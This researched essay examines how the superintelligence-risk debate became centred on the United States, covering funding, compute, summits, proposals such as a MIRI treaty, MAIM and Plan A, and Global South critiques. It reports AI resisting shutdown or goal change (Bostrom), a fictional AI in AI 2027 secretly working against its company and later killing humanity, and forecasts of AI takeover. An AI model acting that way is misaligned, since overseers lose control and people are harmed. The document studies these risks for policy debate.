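# The US-Centred Debate on Superintelligence Risk and What Other Regions Would Add

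## How the debate about AI risk came to be centred on the United States

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Since the 1960s a small group of mathematicians, philosophers and programmers, most of them living in Britain or the United States, have argued that such a system could escape human control and perhaps end human life. The argument remained marginal until 2023, when the heads of leading, mostly American AI companies endorsed a version of it and governments began to hold summits on the subject. Critics in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe, joined by some Americans, say this history has narrowed the debate from the start, limiting which dangers count, whose decisions matter and which remedies people consider. Others reply that the debate belongs where people are building the systems.

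### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second kind includes futures in which everyone survives, for instance under a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Either can occur without the other. If a program on a laptop is misaligned, its owner can still switch it off. A society could also hand so many decisions to AI systems that work as intended that it could no longer take them back in practice.

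There is no settled threshold for superintelligence. In their review of 81 English-language papers on AI and existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote the philosopher Émile Torres, who says the system must be able to outperform "every possible human in all cognitive domains". This is a stricter standard than "virtually all tasks", and much stricter than doing most office work well.

A framing is the choice of what counts as the problem, who the actors are and which solutions people consider. In a US-centred framing, American companies, institutions and rivalries are the setting of both the problem and its solution. Anyone who asks how Washington can stay ahead of Beijing without losing control of its own systems is using this framing, even if they write from Delhi or Shanghai.

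Critics often treat "US-centred", "Western" and "English-speaking" as the same thing, but they mean different things. France is Western and has its own AI companies and its own disputes with the US government. Nigeria, Kenya and India conduct much of their public business in English without being Western. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing publish AI safety papers in English. These distinctions matter when interpreting the evidence. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2020 tally of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, 58% of which came from Europe and North America. That is decent evidence that the West is heavily represented, but it doesn't show how much of that share is American.

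### From Good to the extinction statement

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, set out the core of the argument in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". His reasoning applies to a machine built in any country. A machine that surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

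Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made Good's proviso his life's work. He first wanted to hasten superintelligence, but came to think that a sufficiently capable system would by default pursue goals its makers had not intended. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, developed this concern in academic work. He defined existential risk in a 2002 paper, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined two claims. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The second is that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to resist being switched off or having its goals changed. If both hold, a misaligned superintelligence would resist correction whatever its goal.

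The money was mostly American, although the story so far is about as British as it is American. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, in 2015. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, became the field's largest private funder. It gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million to a new centre for security and technology policy at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, is the main exception among the large donors.

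The companies also came to be centred on the United States. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic there in 2021. Both gave safety as a reason for their founding. By then, many of the people most worried about superintelligence shared donors, and often employers, with many of the people trying to build it.

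In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That May, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese scientists Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin, whose signatures are less often remembered.

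Bareis and colleagues, critics of the whole discourse, trace how quickly it reached politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Center for AI Safety helped to draft a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A speech and a failed bill are fairly weak evidence that the discourse has captured policymaking. Bareis and colleagues also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of US policy. Americans have never agreed about this subject, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's own 2023 manifesto, which lists "existential risk" among the enemy's slogans.

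### The summits

Britain called the first international summit. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories included China, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Nine were American, and the rest came from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

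France held the third AI summit in Paris in February 2025 and replaced "safety" in the title with "action". The United States and Britain declined to sign its closing declaration. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026 and put development and access first. It was the first summit in the series to be held in the Global South, the usual name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania.

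Okolo and Raji (2026) wrote *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* before the New Delhi summit. They credit the earlier meetings with real progress but see in them a "glaring absence of Global Majority leadership", using "Global Majority" for much the same countries as the Global South. Governments from every continent had attended since Bletchley, but none from the Global South had chosen the agenda until 2026.

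### Measuring the concentration

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts English-language articles on AI safety by the country of their authors' institutions. ETO is a project of the Georgetown centre started with Open Philanthropy's money, so even the standard measure of the field is American. ETO's newest figures run to 2024, and an earlier round, *Still a drop in the bucket*, ran to 2023.

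| Share of English-language AI safety articles | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all articles | 30% | 21% |
| China, all articles | 12% | 12% |
| United States, most-cited articles | 44% | 30% |
| China, most-cited articles | 18% | 16% |

Most or all of the American decline is probably not real. The two periods share five of their six years. The older share implies roughly 13,500 American articles, but the newer count is only 11,829, even though American output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Between the two counts, ETO improved its data on where authors work, as its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains. Other changes are easier to believe. India's output grew nearly sixteenfold from a small base and now ranks fifth by volume. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten.

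China leads in AI publication volume, citations and patents, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. The American lead in safety research therefore does not simply reflect a lead in AI research overall.

ETO warns that its safety figures are estimates based on a deliberately broad definition. The definition covers work on bias, robustness and explainability. It excludes research agendas and most public-policy research, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to count. It would include a study of a skewed lending algorithm, but probably not an essay like Good's. The figures also omit articles published only in Chinese and research that companies keep private. They measure work on engineering dependable AI, which only partly overlaps with the debate about superintelligence.

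Funding is harder to measure. Shimabukuro (2026), citing the Stanford index, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times the Chinese figure. That covers the whole industry and excludes state spending, which is important in China. Safety funding comes largely from company budgets and private grants, and a national breakdown of it would mean little anyway, because a Californian foundation may be paying a researcher in Cape Town.

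Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is the most lopsided measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known AI chip clusters, and China had 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, using Epoch's data on who owns chips and measuring by electrical power. Ownership is also concentrated in a few American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. China is unlikely to close the gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's expected output for 2026 at under 4% of Nvidia's.

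These totals do not show where the chips are made or how much of the computing power frontier companies use. According to Stanford HAI, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain is outside the United States. According to Epoch AI, the companies at the frontier probably do not use most of the world's AI compute, so a country's share of chips is a rough guide to its share of the systems that people fear.

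China is much closer to the United States when measured by number of models. Stanford HAI lists 59 notable American models for 2025 and 35 Chinese ones, with industry producing over 90% of the world total. This count weights all notable models equally, however large or small. A chart by the commentator Poleg, which weights Epoch's model data by training compute, shows the United States and China with nearly all of that compute as of August 2026. Both sets of figures rest partly on estimates, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish training details for their largest systems. On this evidence, the frontier is better described as shared by two countries than as American.

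In November 2024, ten members formed an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Only one was African and none was Latin American. China and India did not belong, though both have since set up bodies of their own. Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. Membership did not necessarily mean access to unreleased models, which institutes need for their testing to be useful. The British and American institutes had that access, and in late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

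Critics most often quote a figure about governance. In its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General examined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the Council of Europe's treaty and the Bletchley declaration. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. The first number is partly a result of which initiatives were chosen, since one was a statement by G7 ministers and no country outside the G7 could have taken part in it. The figure of 118 is more robust, but the advisory body left out regional agreements and the UN's own, such as the African Union's continental strategy of July 2024 and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

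Some of this has changed. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in April 2025, at a summit that Rwanda hosted. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a governance dialogue open to every member state. The dialogue first met in 2026. There has been less progress on binding law. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025.

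### "Super intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026 the White House issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gave the debate's central word a new meaning, at least for federal staff. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the rule covers letters, press statements, websites and policy documents but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. A week earlier, President Donald Trump had argued at the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a social media vote between "super" and "superior", which "super" won with 65%.

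The new federal term "superintelligence" covers exactly the technology that US law already calls artificial intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the legal definition, "a machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The term therefore includes spam filters and other software already on people's phones, although superintelligence usually means a hypothetical technology that many people want to prevent.

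The timing added to the confusion, because two progressive members of Congress had proposed a ban on superintelligence six days before the order (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Under the order's definition, their proposal would outlaw all AI. Courts are unlikely to read it that way because, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now. But a reporter or foreign ministry reading an American document now has to work out which meaning of "superintelligence" applies.

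Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the order contains nothing about risk. On the same day, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House that recommends outside audits but sends the auditors' reports to the companies' own boards. Görgen's larger complaint is that governments of the Global South had no part in any of this.

The order's reach has been limited so far. Governor Newsom told Californian agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", and Giella found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a proper legal definition to Congress. The deadline passed in late November, and Giella was still quoting the borrowed definition on 6 December.

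### Concentration, content and consequences

Critics of the US-centred debate usually make three claims: that the debate is concentrated, that the concentration changes its content, and that the change makes policy worse. Counts of papers, chips and signatures are relevant only to the first claim. A field could have all its members in one city and still reach conclusions that hold everywhere. For example, whether Good's reasoning about machines that design machines is correct does not depend on his having done it in Oxford.

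To show that the debate's geographic concentration affects its content, one has to find something that people elsewhere see and those at the centre overlook. Anthony and colleagues offer a possible example. They argue that in much of the Global South, the pressing risks come more from long-standing patterns of extraction and exclusion than from the system failures that safety researchers in the North focus on. Bareis and colleagues report that almost none of the 81 papers they reviewed discusses the material and political conditions on which AI depends, and that none starts from conflicts over chips, the rise of Africa or Chinese visions of AI. But they searched only for papers in English, so they cannot say whether authors writing in Chinese or Portuguese cover these subjects more. A narrow disciplinary focus could also explain the omissions as well as a narrow geographic one. The core argument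 about misalignment may hold across regions, but regions may differ on which failures come first, who is harmed, and whether the natural remedy is an export control, a company pledge or a treaty.

The claim that a narrow debate leads to worse policy is the hardest to establish. A narrow debate might produce better rules if only a handful of companies can build the technology and only one or two governments can restrain them. Anthony and colleagues point to a 2021 poll in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries, but people distrust technology for many reasons, and their distrust doesn't by itself show that policy is bad. Their example from Tanzania is more persuasive. The government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to repair. Existing algorithms, trained on smooth American and European roads, failed on a network that is mostly dirt, so researchers had to build a new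 dataset. The missing knowledge caused a visible problem that someone could fix. Equivalent evidence for rules on superintelligence would be a provision that turned out differently because of who helped write it, along with some reason to think the difference was an improvement.

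## The case for keeping the focus on the United States and China

Many of the people who fear superintelligence agree that the debate revolves around the United States and China, and think it should. At its strongest, their argument goes like this:

1. A superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger everyone, whichever country it came from.
2. Only a handful of companies could build one soon, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese.
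3. The American and Chinese governments can slow or stop those companies more directly than anyone else can.
4. They may have only a year or two in which to do it.
5. So people who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on those two governments.

The case for focusing on the United States and China is about where limited attention does the most good, and it is compatible with valuing all lives equally. Someone could believe that a farmer in Malawi matters exactly as much as a programmer in San Francisco and still conclude that the best way to protect the farmer is to change minds in Washington and Beijing. Counting papers and chips therefore can't refute the argument and, if anything, the chip figures support it.

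### The roles of countries in four texts

Four texts from 2025 have done much to spread versions of this argument. They share a sense of danger but recommend very different things.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that building a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. They say the builder's nationality and motives make no difference, so a ban has to hold everywhere. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 outside international monitoring. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, concedes that some governments may not believe the warning and may continue anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want strict enforcement, and accept that this could mean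 bombing a data centre in a country that refuses to stop. Every country would have the same duties, but only those with good intelligence services and long-range weapons could enforce the ban.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, sets out the ban in legal form. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and outlaws research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Member countries would get supervised computing power and safe AI applications, with penalties for countries that stayed out. The researchers think the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will does not exist yet. A second draft on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty,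 with Annotations*, is meant for "major governments around the world". Its writers say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on threats rather than the treaty MIRI proposes. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state trying to dominate AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or, at the extreme, attacking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the "AI superpowers". They also recommend keeping dangerous AI away from "rogue actors" and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

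*Superintelligence Strategy* stresses that sabotage is relatively easy, and that reasoning applies to more countries than the paper focuses on. Sabotage certainly costs far less than building a frontier model, so a state that could never train one might still be able to cripple one. North Korea, which has skilled hackers but no frontier AI company, is a plausible saboteur.

The most detailed cast belongs to Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. An invented American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. China steals one of its models in February 2027, and American cyberattacks in retaliation do little damage. By September OpenBrain has a system that is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. A joint committee of executives and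 US officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending it votes 6–4 to do so. In the other the race continues and an AI kills everyone with a bioweapon. China mostly reacts to American moves, and when it sounds out American diplomats about arms control, it gets nowhere. (Whether Chinese leaders see themselves as running this race is a separate dispute.)

Countries other than the United States and China have small parts in the scenario. Britain's AI safety institute has been promised that it will see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British government knows nothing of the systems running inside. Russia tries to steal a model but fails because it started too late. When a whistleblower reveals the danger in October, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The scenario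 attributes the committee's vote to public pressure and its members' own fears, not to the summits. By February 2028, in the ending where the committee slows down, African, South American and Middle Eastern countries can only look on, aware of "their growing irrelevance in global affairs".

| Text | Who decides | Who reacts | Who has little or no part | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Major powers acting together | Governments that doubt the danger | States that can neither build nor enforce | A worldwide ban, backed by force |
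| *An International Agreement* | A coalition led by the US and China | States weighing whether to join | States with few chips, except as members | Training caps, chip tracking, limits on research |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "AI superpowers" | Rivals that threaten sabotage | Most states without a frontier company | Deterrence, non-proliferation, competitiveness |
| *AI 2027* | The White House and one US company | China, then US allies, Russia and India | Africa, South America, most of the Middle East | None, as it is a forecast |

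The scenario's writers say they are predicting events and do not endorse many of the choices in either ending. When they write that Africa will be a bystander, they are not proposing that it should be, and a critic of American dominance could make the same prediction.

### From a forecast to a plan

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, published what it thinks should happen instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a deal "between all major world powers", but the plan relies almost entirely on two of them. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, credits the delay of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 to "decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments".

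The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario and contributed some of the new text, explains how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them all into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use systems at that level to work on alignment.

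Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that the deal would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies. Alexander, speaking only for himself, describes the rest of the world as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He thinks even this "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI.

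The plan gives an example of a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on systems that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators find this acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, governments ban a practice everywhere once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum site GreaterWrong, objects that an agreement is supposed to constrain this kind of bargaining, and that neither power is likely to sign a deal that leaves its economy dependent on the outcome of such a phone call. It adds that a two-party deal has nobody to break a tie, and that neither side would want to give a third country that power. One of the plan's writers replied that a loose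 arrangement would still be much better than the present situation, and invited the critic to design a better one.

### What follows from a shared danger

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), writing from a business school in Tunis, rejects the argument's premises. The paper contends that after sixty years nobody has observed any of the conditions the scenarios require, such as sustained self-improvement or misalignment that resists correction. Some of that evidence now looks weaker. The paper stressed that humans had supplied every major advance in model design, and that progress showed no sign of speeding itself up. A year later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was responsible for most of a marked acceleration at Anthropic. This is some evidence that AI can speed up its own development, though not yet of the runaway process that Good described.

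The argument doesn't depend on extinction being certain, either. MIRI asks in its draft how governments should respond if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%. Probably no government would accept such odds from a reactor across its border. If the risk is anywhere near that level, everyone has a stake in reducing it.

A shared danger does not give everyone a stake in the same remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, while Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to keep competing under the threat of sabotage, though all of them fear superintelligence. Each proposal would also affect some places more than others. A limit of eight unmonitored chips would end the business of a frontier company in San Francisco. A university in Nairobi that wanted a ninth chip for crop research would lose much less money, but it would need approval from an international authority in which Kenya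 might have little say. Under MAIM, if an American company trained its models in Abu Dhabi, a rival's strike would hit Abu Dhabi.

Plan A raises a similar privacy problem. Governments would monitor most AI use inside the data centres, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that they could read almost anything passing through, because only a small fraction of the world's computing power would come with a guarantee that operators delete users' data. The critic is thinking of citizens and their own governments, but a Brazilian ministry or an Indonesian bank would also have to worry about inspectors from two foreign powers. The plan's writer answered that it would still work if a much larger share were private. This concession suggests that at least some terms could change without making the scheme less safe, and people outside the two main powers would have obvious reasons to ask for a larger private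 share.

### How much the two governments control

The figures on compute strongly support the claim that few companies could build superintelligence soon. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the European Union's share of compute at only 5%, a third of China's. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps the US executive branch informed because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". This is roughly right as a matter of law, since no parliament in Europe or Africa can seize a data centre in Texas.

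It is less clear whether the two governments would use their power. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that American data centres are private property, that Congress controls the budget, that courts hear constitutional claims, and that formal treaties need the Senate's consent. A frightened president could not simply override these constraints. To attract China, Plan A offers access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks Washington would refuse these concessions. If they were reversed, Beijing would see the deal as containment. The plan's writer, replying to the similar worry that a confident China would see no need for a deal, said that whichever country is behind has more reason to want one. This is plausible, but it also means that the leading country has less reason to agree.

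Open-weight models pose a different problem. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them, and no government can recall the copies. Plan A would therefore ban further advanced open-weight releases. Plan A says it could still work without that ban, but countries that rely on such models would presumably want to know whether the version they were signing included it.

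Before an AI model's weights are published, the US and Chinese governments have a great deal of control over whether it spreads, but afterwards they have very little. Publishing the weights gives everyone a capability that already exists. Training a much more capable model still takes a great many chips, and the companies that have them are mostly American and Chinese. Open weights are therefore a good reason to focus on the two governments if the aim is to prevent the first superintelligence, but they give little reason to do so if the aim is to stop people in many countries from misusing models that are already public.

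The distinction would disappear if training needed far less computing power. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having large-scale compute to exploit it. The second view fits current spending better, since companies would not be buying chips on this scale if they knew how to do without them. But Alexander, who favours the plan, concedes that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, deals that don't rely on trust "become impossible", because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. Alexander expects this within decades, which is one reason the plan aims to finish its work by about 2040.

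The number of governments that need to take part in an agreement depends on how much hardware a dangerous system needs. Two governments and the countries that supply them with chips may be enough while it takes a data centre the size of a town, but almost every government would have to take part if a university's computer room were enough. An agreement meant to last fifteen years has to allow for some fall in the hardware needed, which is a reason to give other countries a stake in it early.

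### Urgency

The evidence that time is short has grown stronger, although forecasts have moved in both directions. When *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, its writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI systems to surpass humans at nearly everything, but their median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would have put the transition to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

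METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, this acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

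With so little time, a conference of 190 governments looks likely to fail. Each additional government brings its own demands and can hold out for more, and the US government has shown little interest in giving UN bodies authority over AI. Kokotajlo's preferred model is the wartime cooperation between Washington and Moscow, in which officials who distrusted one another stayed in constant touch about a shared problem. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials doing the same. Such close contact seems hard to maintain among forty delegations.

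The argument from urgency is a good reply to anyone who wants a universal treaty first, but a weaker defence of a deal between two countries, which would also be slow. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, and Friedman notes that by the project's own assessment much of the core work has not started or is behind schedule. The plan's writers put the chance of something like it happening at only 5–20%. If Christiano is right about the next twelve months, an inspected agreement with China will come too late, and the urgent task is for the American government to restrain American companies by itself, which leaves only one country at the centre. Kokotajlo has moved some way towards this position, and now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. Much of China's progress builds on American work, so slowing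 American development would also slow China's.

Widening an agreement need not take long, either. The podcast's host asked Kokotajlo about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the treaty's history supports both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. States without nuclear weapons won several changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The wider negotiations took eleven months, after years of talks between the superpowers. India had sat on the committee but refused to sign a treaty it considered unequal, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Eleven months is short for a treaty, but it would use up most of the time Christiano thinks may be left.

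The need for speed is mainly a reason to let the United States and China sign first, not to ignore what later members will need. Asking a dozen governments which terms would keep them from joining takes weeks, and it can happen while engineers are still building the monitoring equipment.

### Leaving a country out

Writers may give a country no role because they judged that it couldn't change the outcome, or because they never considered whether it could. The text looks the same either way, but one way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen to the plan if the country refused to cooperate. If the plan would be unaffected, the omission reflects the country's lack of power, and the writers may be right about the world. If the plan would fail, they have made a mistake by their own standards.

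By this test, the treatment of South America and most of Africa in *AI 2027* looks like a judgement about power rather than an oversight, because the scenario mentions these regions and describes their influence as fading. Britain's ignorance is also a deliberate part of the plot. It results from a loophole in how a company might define "deployment", which British officials could take as a useful warning.

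Taiwan is harder to leave out. In the scenario, its main chipmaker, TSMC, supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading the island, and both sides move forces around it, yet Taiwan's own government makes no decisions in the main story. Alexander's account of Plan A likewise places all the important chip companies in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and would bargain hard over them. How strong their position is remains open, but a plan that depends on controlling every new chip has to account for the places that make them.

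Friedman's sharpest example is Mongolia. Plan A proposes putting some American data centres there and some Chinese ones in Canada, so that each power could destroy the other's machines if the deal broke down. Friedman complains that this treats both countries as "strategically convenient geography". Neither host has a frontier AI programme to match the leaders, so both would count for little in a list of AI powers, but the plan needs their consent to host foreign data centres that are put there partly so they can be destroyed. If Mongolia refused, the planners would at least have to find another site.

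The strategic argument for leaving out countries whose refusal would change nothing may be sound, but it offers those countries little comfort. In the scenario's more hopeful ending, the American committee that controls the superintelligence wonders whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, and mostly avoids the question. A world government later emerges with United Nations branding and "obvious U.S. control". The writers don't recommend this. Plan A is more generous, but Alexander calls the inclusion of other countries "a nice gesture for our utopian scenario", and a country that receives its share of the benefits as a gesture cannot insist on it. A government in that position could accept the whole case for focusing on Washington and Beijing and still decide to spend its own effort on acquiring something they both need.

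## The case that talk of superintelligence hides present harms and power

The case for concentrating on Washington and Beijing treats superintelligence as the problem that most needs solving. Many critics reject that premise and think talk of a future catastrophe does harm now, whether or not the catastrophe ever comes. They claim that money, attention and laws that could protect people from today's AI go to a hypothetical system instead. They also claim that companies gain authority by warning of a danger that only they seem able to manage. Critics usually make both claims, but either could be true without the other, and the evidence for the second is better.

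### Harms that already exist

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine, O'Sullivan lists many neglected harms. In Amazon warehouses, handheld devices set workers' routes and automated systems dismiss people who fall behind. Hundreds of thousands of content moderators, most of them in the Global South, view child abuse and sexual violence so that AI systems can learn to filter it. They earn a fraction of Silicon Valley wages, and many suffer psychological trauma. Border agencies use AI to judge asylum seekers' honesty from their voices and faces. In Memphis, Elon Musk's AI company emits between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other hazardous pollutants in Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black district.

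Plenty of this harm happens inside the United States, as in Memphis. But critics also object that much of the worst work in the AI supply chain is done abroad, while a few companies keep the profits and make the decisions. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, examines the labour and materials behind AI infrastructure, and monopolies over infrastructure and regulation. Png wants to restructure AI governance so that people from the Global South have substantive roles in it, which goes further than the usual calls for "inclusive" governance.

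In July 2026 two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, took a similar complaint to the UN's new dialogue on AI governance. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), published by the Association for Progressive Communications, they say that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water. The two countries have a similar combined share in Epoch AI's estimate of known chip clusters, although Epoch counted clusters by location rather than owner. The coalitions blame Chinese companies as well as American ones, so they don't treat American dominance as the whole problem.

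They make five demands:

- an end to "AI extractivism"
- "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate diplomacy under which every country has duties but richer ones carry more of the burden
- action against corporate impunity in data and AI supply chains
- rules on data that deliver global equity
- investment in global public compute

None of these is specifically about losing control of a superintelligence. The coalitions think the many AI summits have failed to address the core issues.

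### How the future comes to outweigh the present

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, try to explain why present harms get less attention than superintelligence. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decision-making. They mainly criticise effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and impartial calculation, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions.

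Loi and colleagues object to the longtermist calculation, which multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value. Suppose that a research project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and that a trillion people might live in the future if humanity survives. The project then saves a million lives in expectation. A labour law certain to save 100,000 people would look only a tenth as valuable, and a larger guess about the future population would widen the gap. Loi and colleagues conclude that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method.

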